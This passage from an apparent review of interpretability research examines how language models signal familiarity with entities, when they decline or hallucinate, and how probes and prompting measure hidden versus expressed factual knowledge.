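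Results from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B both support the general idea that recognition holds back refusal, but the details of the circuit may differ between models. In Gemma, the signal for an unknown name was enough to produce refusals, while the signal for a known name did little to remove them. In Haiku, the known-name signal could remove a refusal, but the unknown-name signal couldn't produce one for Jordan.

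### Familiar names with missing facts

The same researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their colleagues, it declined. For Karpathy, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and held back the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these "known" features strongly enough, the model declined this question too. The model had apparently answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, even though it did not have a paper of his to give.

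A signal at the subject's name is bound to make this kind of error. The hidden state there can't reflect the words that follow, so a feature at " Obama" has the same value in "Barack Obama taught law in" and "Barack Obama was born in". It can indicate that the model has information about Obama, but not whether that information includes his birthplace.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared how well four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights recognise athletes with how accurately they describe them. At every size, linear probes separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Brzezinka then asked each model who 42 famous athletes were, asking about each one five times. From smallest to largest, the models answered correctly all five times for 0, 2, 10 and 19 athletes. Under more lenient grading, which ignored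 harmless omissions and answers cut off by the length limit, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. The small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

These models declined only twice in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, and both refusals came from the largest model. So a model can distinguish real names from invented ones internally without using the distinction to decide whether to answer. Gemma-4-12B does decline, and steering shows that its refusals depend on familiarity, but a model probably has to learn this link in training.

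The familiarity signal seems to reflect how much text about a subject a model was trained on. In the study that included Gemma-4-12B, Brzezinka compared familiarity scores with page views on Polish Wikipedia. The correlation was 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo, which is not specialised in Polish, and 0.28 in PLLuM-12B, which Polish developers built by training Mistral-NeMo further on Polish text. A model trained on more text about someone has usually learned more facts about them, so familiarity is a useful cue, though it is a cue about the subject as a whole rather than about any particular fact.

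### Why some relations invite invention

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, found that whether a model declines a question about an invented person depends greatly on the relation asked about, such as father or profession, and not only on whether the model recognises the subject. They propose that the effect of the relation depends on how simply the model gets from the subject to the object.

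For some relations, one fixed formula does fairly well for every subject:

- ô = Ws + b

Here s is the model's vector for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and ô is the predicted vector for the object, France. The matrix W and the vector b are specific to the relation "is in the country of" and are the same for every landmark. Lu and colleagues call a relation linear if it fits such a formula. For each relation, they fitted W and b on three quarters of the real facts and tested them on the rest. A relation's score was the average of cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o), where o is the model's actual vector for the object. This measures how much closer the predicted vector is to the object's vector than the subject's vector is. The relation between a star and its constellation scored 0.92, and the relation between a company and its chief executive scored 0.62.

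The researchers then invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked four models with 7 to 8 billion weights about them. Any specific answer counted as a hallucination, since the subjects did not exist. The more linear the relation, the more often the models answered instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 across the four models. The correlation was also 0.58 in Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion weights.

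Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear formula that maps real landmarks to their countries will also produce something close to a country for an invented landmark. This gives the model a plausible answer and makes it less likely to decline. When the relation is not linear, no such answer is available. On real subjects, the models were more accurate on linear relations, and their wrong answers were more often of the right type. For example, one model named Nike as the maker of the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting. The answer was wrong, and probably prompted by the word "shoe", but it was the right type because Nike is a company that makes products.

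This evidence is correlational, as Lu and colleagues stress, and each correlation rests on only 15 relations. Linear relations may simply have fewer possible answers, which would make them easier to guess. For example, there are 88 official constellations, but a chief executive could have almost any name. Lu and colleagues controlled for how concentrated the answers were and found that linearity still helped to predict hallucination, but they say their controls don't fully separate the two explanations. A direct test would be to change the model's use of the formula and check whether the model declines to answer more often.

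### Judging the question instead of the name

A signal at the end of a question can reflect the relation being asked about, unlike one at the subject's name. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature at the end of the question in an older chat model, Gemma 2B, that activates on text about undisclosed or undetermined information. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, which is better than chance but much weaker than the near-perfect separation of famous and invented names.

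Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied this sort of judgement more directly. Psychologists use "feeling of knowing" for a person's sense that they could answer a question. Fu and colleagues use it for a model's reply when someone asks whether it can answer a question correctly, and they make no claim about experience. Their score is the probability of "yes" as a share of the two possible replies:

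- J = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

Fu and colleagues used causal tracing to find where the judgement forms in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They looked for the layers that restored the original judgement, and the effect peaked about two thirds of the way through the layers. In the 7-billion-weight model, the peak stayed at layer 20 or 21 of 28 across six wordings of the question. Earlier researchers had located factual associations about one third of the way through, and Fu and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the judgement is separate from recall.

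The comparison is less informative than it looks because the one-third figure came from other models and refers to where information about a subject builds up, whereas answers form later. The rise that Jiang and colleagues saw for correct answers, at around layer 20 of 32, is also nearly two thirds of the way through. A "yes" might appear late because it is an answer, as "Honolulu" is.

Training can improve either a model's knowledge or its judgement of what it knows while damaging the other, which is a stronger sign that the two are separate. Fu and colleagues trained seven models on new facts, and then on the judgement itself. The AUROC figures in the table measure how well J separates the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong.

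| Model | Accuracy before → after new facts | AUROC before → after new facts | AUROC after judgement training too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.52 → 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.53 → 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.74 → 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.72 → 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.82 → 0.79 | 0.84 |
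| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.74 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, but the judgement got worse in six. Most of the falls were small, and the two smallest models had almost no ability to judge to begin with, so much of the result depends on the large drop in Qwen2.5-3B. Fu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they inserted 200 facts by editing a model's weights. Accuracy on those facts rose from 4% to 64%, while the AUROC of the judgement fell from 0.59 to 0.55. If the model worked out J by checking whether it could retrieve the answer, J should have improved along with the answers.

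Other experiments suggest that the judgement responds instead to related context and to how consistently the model repeats an answer. Fu and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had already trained to judge its own answers. Its average J was 0.60 for a set of questions on their own, 0.18 when unrelated words came first, and 0.67 when related words did. Related sentences containing false information raised it to 0.77, even though accuracy fell slightly, from 40.8% to 39.7%. Fu and colleagues also collected 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts. J averaged 0.41 where the wrong answers varied most and 0.81 where the model nearly always repeated the same one. A strong but misleading association, such as the one between Obama and Chicago, would produce this kind of repeated error, so J may be least reliable for associated hallucinations.

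### Whether recognition is self-knowledge

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that their features may be a form of self-knowledge, meaning that the model represents something about its own abilities. This is reasonable in a narrow sense, because the features track whether the model can supply facts about a subject and affect whether it attempts an answer. The Anthropic researchers are more cautious and say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects a deeper awareness of what the model knows or just a plausible guess from how familiar the name is. The Karpathy error fits the second reading, because it is the kind of error that guessing from familiarity would produce.

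Researchers can test whether a model's confidence reflects more than familiarity by controlling for the subject's fame and checking whether confidence still depends on knowing the particular fact. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports such a comparison in commercial and open models. In GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, the subject's fame predicted stated confidence better than whether the model had earlier answered correctly. In Claude, the two predicted it about equally well. Among obscure subjects, where differences in fame no longer predicted confidence, models were slightly more confident about facts they had got right. The effect explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence, but familiarity with the subject can't easily account for it.

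Accurate models can also look more self-aware than they are. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models factual questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's self-reports matched its performance on 91% of questions. But it got 93% of the questions right, so it could have matched 93% by always claiming to know. Park and colleagues therefore used a measure from psychology that corrects for a habit of saying yes:

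- d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

H is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model claimed to know the answer, and F is the same share for wrongly answered ones. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A model whose claims are unrelated to whether it answers correctly has a d′ of 0, and Park and colleagues describe 1 as moderate. Their figures imply that Gemini 3 Flash claimed to know 97% of the answers it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.68. GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.29, but training that rewarded accurate self-reports raised its score to 1.02.

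Park and colleagues also tried to rule out familiarity as the explanation. They taught a model fictional facts, trained it to report what it knew using only real trivia, and found that its reports about the fictional facts improved as well. This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn to judge more than how famous a subject is. It isn't decisive, because teaching a model fictional facts also makes the fictional names familiar. The test separates knowledge from familiarity only if the model had also encountered the names in the questions it got wrong.

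## Right answers that a model holds internally but does not give

A model's familiarity with a subject is only a rough guide to whether it has a particular fact. Some researchers who look inside the model for the fact itself report that hidden states can favour the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one, and many conclude that models know more than their outputs show. Testing this requires a measure of knowledge that works for both hidden states and outputs. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposed one.

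### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A single answer is weak evidence of what a model knows. The answer may change when someone rewords the question, and a model that accepts "NYC" may still reject "New York City". Gekhman and colleagues therefore score many candidate answers to each question. They pair every right answer with every wrong answer of the same type and count how often the right one scores higher:

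- K = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher score) / (all pairs)

Suppose a model has to name the capital of France. It gives a probability of 0.40 to "Paris" and 0.05 to "the city of Paris", which are both right, and 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02 to three wrong cities. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. "Paris" is more probable than all three wrong cities, but "the city of Paris" is more probable than only the last one, so K is 4/6, or 0.67, even though the model's top answer is right. If the wrong cities had probabilities of 0.41, 0.02 and 0.01 instead, the top answer would be wrong, but K would still be 0.67.

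Gekhman and colleagues say that the model has perfect knowledge of the fact when K is exactly 1. Their full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, but their experiments used only one wording.

K resembles AUROC but compares only answers to the same question. A scorer therefore can't raise K by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, which is an advantage over many tests of hallucination detectors.

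### Hidden knowledge as a gap between scorers

K depends on where the scores come from. An external scorer uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens in its output, while an internal scorer can also use hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if some internal scorer has a higher average K than every external one, by more than chance would explain.

They tried three external scorers:

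- P(a | q), the probability that the model generates answer a to question q
- P(a | q)^(1/n), where n is the number of tokens in the answer, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage
- P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when someone shows it the question and the answer

Their internal scorer was a linear probe that received the model's hidden state after the question and a candidate answer. They trained it mostly on facts the model appeared to know. For each of 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly, they trained the probe on the right answer and a wrong one, which they obtained by sampling more randomly. If the wrong answers had come from questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect unfamiliar questions instead of wrong answers.

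The test covered instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, book authors, product makers and musicians' record labels. These answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question and had another language model grade them. For 64% of questions, the samples did not include the exact answer in the database, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

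In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher K than the best external scorer. The probe's K was 40% higher on average (0.7 instead of 0.5, for example), with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external scorer, so the models were better at checking answers than at producing them.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's candidates received these scores:

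| Candidate | Correct? | P(a \| q) | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **0.375** | **0.625** | **1** |

By this measure, Gemma has perfect knowledge of who makes the bus, although it would answer "BMW" about three times in four. But K depends only on the order in which the probe ranks the answers. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 of being correct, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected all six answers. A preference for answers that repeat a word from the question would also have ranked the two Volvo answers highest.

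### Answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples

In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. The share was 7.2% under a stricter count, which required that no wording of the right answer had appeared and that its probability was below 0.01. Luck is unlikely to explain these results. Gekhman and colleagues' counts for questions about spouses work out to more than 200 candidates per question, so a random ranking would rarely put the right answer first.

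These cases limit how much choosing better among samples can improve accuracy. When the models picked the most probable token at each step, they answered 21.2% of questions correctly on average. Choosing the sample with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%, and adding the database's answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%.

A larger gap in K did not mean a larger gain in accuracy. Choosing answers by probe score improved Gemma's accuracy by only 4% in relative terms, although Gemma had the largest gap. Llama had the smallest gap, and its accuracy improved by 15%. K counts every pair equally, so a scorer can raise it by improving the order far down the list without putting a right answer on top. The gap also depends on how poor the external scorers are. The 57% figure therefore doesn't show that Gemma has the most unused right answers.

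### Other explanations for the gap

The definition requires an internal scorer to beat every external one, but an experiment can test only a few external scorers. The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on 2,000 questions with graded answers, while the external scorers were not trained. A fairer comparison would use a small classifier trained on the same questions with only output probabilities as input.

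The probe may have learned to prefer answers that look like database entries, because every right answer in its training set matched the database's answer exactly, while the wrong answers came from very random sampling. The added answer is always a database entry, so the probe could therefore rank it first even without detecting that it is right. To test this, researchers could add wrong entries from the same database, such as other people's spouses, and check whether the probe ranks those first too.

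The form of an answer can reveal whether it is right. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small Qwen3 models write conclusions to logic problems, then predicted which were correct from ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness. For the 4-billion-weight model, these features reached an AUROC of at least 0.95, while probes on its hidden states reached at most 0.84. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. A person's name offers far fewer clues, so the same problem is probably milder in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment.

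Villuri and colleagues also studied a task in which the answer's form carried no information. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether the proposed conclusion followed in each of 1,200 logic problems, and in half of them it did. The model replied "YES" every time, so it scored exactly 50%, but a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

Most of this information was already in the model's output. Before picking a token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible token. Here the logit for "YES" was always higher than the logit for "NO", but the difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions and separated them from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89. When the researchers counted a reply as "YES" only if the difference exceeded a fitted threshold, accuracy rose to 81%. In the 8-billion-weight model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008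 higher than the logit difference's.

Some of the probe's success did not depend on logic. A probe still reached 0.82 after the researchers removed the premises, probably because many of the invalid conclusions were implausible on their own.

A badly placed threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the scores. Their probe also beat P(True), which is the same kind of signal as the difference between "YES" and "NO". The two studies tested different abilities, since the logic problems supplied all the necessary information in the prompt and the factual questions required recall. Still, the logic results are a good reason to compare every probe with the model's own output scores before concluding that the probe has found hidden knowledge.

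### Reading the right answer and selecting it

Ruscio and Thompson, whose experiments on reworded questions were described earlier, ask whether the first token of the right answer is readable from the middle layers and whether the model selects that token at the output, rather than asking what the model knows. They tested the same eight models on 500 factual questions each and studied the failures, in which some other word or number outranked the right first token. Each model had between 358 and 426 failures.

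The right token counts as readable if its best score in the middle layers beats the best score of every decoy token. For a question about someone's birthplace, the decoys are the first tokens of up to eight other people's birthplaces. This comparison rules out cases where the hidden states indicate only that the answer is some city. With eight decoys, a method with no information about the answer would pick the right token about one time in nine, or 11%.

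Ruscio and Thompson used three methods, which they call readers. The first is the logit lens, applied directly to the middle layers. The second, the "tuned" reader, begins by estimating the final hidden state, using a formula fitted without information about right answers. The third is a probe trained on up to 1,500 other questions to prefer right tokens to decoys. As a control, they trained an identical probe on the same candidates but labelled a random one as right.

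| Reader | Share of failures in which the right token was readable (range across eight models) |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
| Tuned reader | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% |
| Control probe with random labels | 10.0–14.9% |
| All three readers agree (control excluded) | 9.8–16.0% |

The control probe did about as well as chance, and the trained probe did much better in every model. So the right token was decodable in a substantial minority of failures.

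The three readers often marked different failures as readable. In Llama-3.1-8B, which had 358 failures, the logit lens marked 129 as readable, the tuned reader 151 and the trained probe 108, but only 47 were marked by all three. Across the models, the logit lens and the trained probe both marked only 25% to 35% of the failures that at least one of them marked. A count of the facts that a model holds but does not give therefore depends heavily on which reader is used.

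### What it takes to change the model's selection

At the output, the model selects the token with the highest logit. Ruscio and Thompson measure how close the right token came with the selection margin:

- margin = (logit of the right token) − (logit of its strongest competitor)

A negative margin means that the model selects something else. Each token has a fixed output vector, and its logit is the product of two numbers:

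- logit = support × length

Length is the norm of the token's output vector. Support is how far the final hidden state extends in that vector's direction, so it changes from prompt to prompt.

In an invented example, " Honolulu" has a support of 7 and a length of 2, giving a logit of 14, while " Chicago" has a logit of 15. The margin is −1, so the model selects " Chicago". Suppose right answers typically have a support of 8. A researcher can edit the final hidden state to give " Honolulu" this support, which raises its logit to 16. The two output vectors partly overlap, so the edit also raises the logit of " Chicago", perhaps to 15.5. " Honolulu" now has the higher logit, so the model selects it. If " Chicago" had started at 16, the edit would have raised it to 16.5, and the model would still have selected " Chicago".

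Ruscio and Thompson made this edit for every failure, using the median support among answers that the same model got right. They compared it with several other edits:

| Edit to the final hidden state | Failures in which the right first token then ranked first |
|---|---|
| Set the right token's support to its typical level in correct answers | 83.0–92.2% |
| Set the competitor's support to the typical level for competitors of correct answers | 2.6–7.6% |
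| Both of these | 85.6–96.7% |
| Random change of the same size as the edit to the right token | 0.0–0.6% |
| Remove a direction associated with common tokens | 1.7–5.4% |

The last edit tests whether the model fails because it favours common tokens over rarer ones. In 67% to 82% of failures, the average final hidden state already favoured the wrong token over the right one, and this bias was linked to token frequency. But removing the associated direction corrected few answers, and in most failures the right token lacked support.

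These figures come from the current version of the paper. The original code normalised the final hidden state twice, so the distorted state reproduced the model's top token in only 16% to 88% of checks, depending on the model. The corrected code does so in 96% to 100%. The original version reported that raising the right token's support almost never helped Qwen2.5-3B. The current figure is 90.7%, but the prompts also changed between versions. Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn their earlier division of models into two types and added five Qwen3 models. Among these, the same edit worked for 47% of failures in the model with 0.6 billion weights and 85% in the one with 14 billion.

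A high success rate does not show that the model had the answer, because the researcher has to know the right token to make the edit, and the same edit would probably make the model select many wrong tokens too. Ruscio and Thompson therefore claim only that adding support is enough to change the selection. When they matched readable failures with unreadable ones that had similar margins, the edit worked less often on the readable ones in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although in three models the difference could be due to chance.

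Fixing the first token usually doesn't fix the answer either. When Ruscio and Thompson made the edit and let the models continue, the right first token appeared in 83% to 93% of failures, but the full answer was right in only 31% to 38%. Many names begin with the same token, so a model can start correctly and still name the wrong person. Some of the right answers may also be partly due to the hint that the first token provides, since a first name narrows down who the answer could be.

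### Whether a decodable answer is a known answer

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained a "knowledge probe" to predict the right option from a model's hidden states. Whenever the probe was right, the paper treated the model as possessing the relevant signal "in linearly accessible form". The probe's success shows that a linear formula can recover the answer. But the formula may work partly because of the probe's training, so a correct probe may not be enough to credit the model with the answer.

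*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a powerful enough probe can recover anything computable from the model's input. If the probe were itself a large language model, for example, it could work out the question and the proposed answer from Gemma's hidden states, then use its own stored facts to judge the answer. A linear probe is far too simple to do this. Gekhman and colleagues also kept the training facts separate from the test facts, so their probe can't have learned who makes the Volvo B58.

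The probe could still have learned a general rule. For example, married people often share a surname, so it might learn to prefer candidates whose surname matches the subject's. This would raise K on new questions even if the model had stored no link between the two people.

A common safeguard is the control task, which *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced for probes of grammar. Researchers assign each word an arbitrary label and train the probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, any success should come from the probe's own capacity to learn. Selectivity is the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the hidden states came from a randomly initialised model, so it depends on the hidden states as well as on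 the probe. Random labels also can't expose a rule such as the one about surnames, because the rule works only when the labels are real.

Another approach is to test probes on facts that a model can't have learned. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with OLMo 2, a family of open models whose training data is public. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from documents in the training data and collected others about events after the models' release. Across models with 7 to 32 billion weights, linear probes that separated correct from incorrect answers scored 71% to 83% on facts from the documents and 51% to 64% on the later events, where chance is roughly 50%. If the probes mostly supplied the information themselves, their scores on the later events should have been higher. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers removed every question about later events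 that any of the models could answer without seeing the answer options.

Ye and colleagues also conclude that models encode rare facts that they fail to express. For entities that appeared only once in the training data, the probe scored 84% on the 7-billion-weight model, while the model itself chose the right option 54% of the time. They warn that the two figures are not directly comparable. Also, a hidden state can indicate that an answer is doubtful without containing a better one. Gekhman and colleagues make the same point about earlier probes, so they rank all the candidate answers to a question. The 32-billion-weight results also make it hard to treat a probe's score as an amount of knowledge. The probe scored higher on the rarest entities (84%) than on the most common ones (72%), although the model answered 68% of the questions about the rarest entities correctly and 92% of those about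 the most common.

Even when a probe succeeds on new facts, the signal may not be specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on a different model's hidden states usually did about as well as probes on the model's own, partly because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions. When the probes were tested only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, those using the model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. A model's hidden states therefore carry some information about its recall that another model's lack, but much of a probe's accuracy can come from detecting how hard the question is. K avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same question.

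Methods that read a model's hidden states can also miss facts that the model has. Jiang and colleagues studied only facts that Llama-2-7B-chat could supply under some wording of the prompt. The logit lens ranked the first token of the right answer highest in 78% of cases where the model answered correctly, but in only 31% where it answered incorrectly, measured at the layer where this happened most often. Failing to read an answer from the hidden states is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the fact, because the fact may be in the weights without reaching the hidden states for that prompt.

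An experiment by Ruscio and Thompson bears on whether models use the right answers that can be read from their hidden states. In failures where the logit lens could read the right token, they removed that token's direction from the middle layer where it was strongest. This lowered the final margin by 1.4 to 3.5 in the original eight models, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. The readable information was therefore helping the right answer, though not enough for it to win. This is a modest kind of use, because layers add to a hidden state instead of replacing it, so part of the signal could pass straight to the output without any later layer drawing on it.

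Ruscio and Thompson say that their measure of readability should not be interpreted as a belief. Gekhman and colleagues do speak of knowledge, but they define it relative to a scorer, so the same model can know a fact by one scorer and not by another. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, suggest that the right prompt might bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's hidden states. Another wording was enough to produce the facts that Jiang and colleagues studied. The suggestion has yet to be tested on the answers that never appeared in Gekhman and colleagues' 1,000 samples, because every sample came from the same wording of the question.

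## Defining knowledge by the answers a model gives

Researchers can test for knowledge without looking inside a model, by asking it questions and grading the answers. These tests work on commercial models whose weights are not public, and there is no probe that might have supplied the answer itself. But a model's answer can change with the wording, so researchers have to decide how many prompts to try and how many of them the model must get right. (K, the measure in the previous section, compares scores for candidate answers instead.)

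### One sentence, one answer

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". They said that a model knows a fact if it fills the gap correctly, here with "Florence". They wrote one sentence pattern for each relation, such as place of birth.

The result can depend on the choice of pattern. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) asked BERT who made Microsoft's DirectX software. BERT is an early Google model that can fill a gap anywhere in a sentence. The table shows the probabilities it gave to the two leading answers.

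| Sentence | "Microsoft" | "Intel" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectX is developed by ___ | 11.0% | 34.6% | Does not know |
| DirectX is created by ___ | 10.8% | 10.0% | Knows |

The right answer was slightly less probable in the sentence that BERT completed correctly. The verdict changed only because "Intel" became much less probable.

Petroni and colleagues expected that other patterns would sometimes work better, so they described their scores as a lower bound on what models know. Jiang, Xu and colleagues raised the score of the smaller version of BERT from 31.1% to 39.6% by searching for better patterns and combining them. But a score is a lower bound only if every right answer reflects knowledge, and a model can complete a sentence correctly without knowing the fact. On the same benchmark, always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0%, partly because more than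 half of the answers about people's native language are "French". A review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), notes that BERT could also guess some answers from shallow cues in the wording.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, collected 328 paraphrases for 38 relations and found that every model they tested answered them inconsistently. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) still use the simple definition in their survey, *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, where a model masters a piece of knowledge if it can correctly answer the corresponding question.

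### Errors made with and without the knowledge

A model that answers incorrectly may lack the fact, or it may have the fact and fail to use it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tried to separate these cases in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B. They put each question in a neutral prompt, after three other questions with correct answers, and collected six answers, consisting of the model's most probable answer and five random samples. They concluded that the model had the knowledge if all six were right and lacked it if none were. They set aside questions with a mix of right and wrong answers.

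They then took the questions that a model had answered correctly all six times and asked them again in four other settings. In the mildest, the models were told to be entirely factual and precise, and they got 4% to 12% of the questions wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had answered that Greenland's national animal was the polar bear, but now answered that it was the Arctic fox. In the harshest, the prompt began with three questions and false answers to them, and the error rate rose to between 11% and 24%. Errors in the mildest setting are better evidence that a model failed to use what it knew, because a model that reads three false answers may just continue the pattern.

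Different models made these errors on different questions. For each pair of models, Simhi and colleagues took the questions that both had the knowledge to answer and calculated the overlap in their errors:

- overlap = (questions both models got wrong) / (questions at least one got wrong)

The overlap between two models' errors ranged from 0.1 to 0.36. If two models each missed 10% of the questions at random, the expected overlap would be about 0.05, so the models share some weaknesses. But most errors were specific to one model, and the researchers recommend building a separate set of labels for each model.

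They also tried adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model and setting, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors it made when it didn't know. Part of this difference comes from how they selected the questions. The model had already answered every question in the first group correctly six times, so almost any change to the prompt would probably restore some correct answers.

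### Encoding a fact and knowing it

Calderon and colleagues use an easy test for whether a model has stored a fact and a demanding one for whether it knows the fact. For each question q, they collect eight answers and calculate a grade, leaving out answers that are only partly right or that they can't assess:

- g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of two prompts that resemble its training data. It knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four ordinary questions about it.

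One of their facts comes from the Wikipedia page on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The first training-like prompt is the opening of the page, cut off just before Paterson's name, and the model has to continue it. The second gives the same text but ends by asking for the bassist's name. The four ordinary questions leave out the passage. Two ask, in different words, who the bassist was. The other two reverse the fact and ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians.

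The researchers asked the ordinary questions with and without "thinking", which is text that a model writes to work through a question before it answers. They did not allow thinking in the encoding test, because the model might work out the answer from other facts. The results place each fact in one of five profiles. (Fewer than 0.5% of facts passed the knowledge test without thinking but failed the encoding test, and the researchers excluded these.)

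| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72% | 62% | 36% | 1% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 15% | 22% | 9% | 1% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 11% | 12% | 32% | 13% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 2% | 4% | 23% | 85% |

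"Recall" here covers only correct answers about facts that the model encodes, which is narrower than its meaning in earlier sections.

The percentages come from WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts that Calderon and colleagues built from Wikipedia. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the questions and used Google Search to discard any with more than one possible answer. The researchers then tested 13 models, which gave more than four million answers.

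GPT-5 and the Gemini-3 models, among the strongest of their time, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all facts (the paper's introduction gives 25% to 33%). In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but did not know directly. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main problem for strong models is now recalling facts rather than storing them. Consistent with this, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

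### Which facts are hard to recall

Models had more trouble recalling facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages than from popular ones. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the facts it had encoded from the most visited fifth and 63.3% of those from the least visited fifth.

Reversing a question also made recall harder. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. These figures, combined with the share of facts for which it passed all four questions, imply that it failed in both directions for only about 8% of encoded facts. So in most cases where GPT-5 "did not know" an encoded fact, it could answer reliably in one direction.

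The gap between direct and reverse questions mostly disappeared when models chose from four options. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that models store the link in both directions. But a model could also pick Paterson's band from four names by checking who played bass in each one, which requires only the link from band to bassist.

Rewording alone had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. The tests compared overall success rates, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the earlier findings on paraphrases. If one wording works for half the facts and another works for the other half, the rates are equal even though every verdict depends on the wording.

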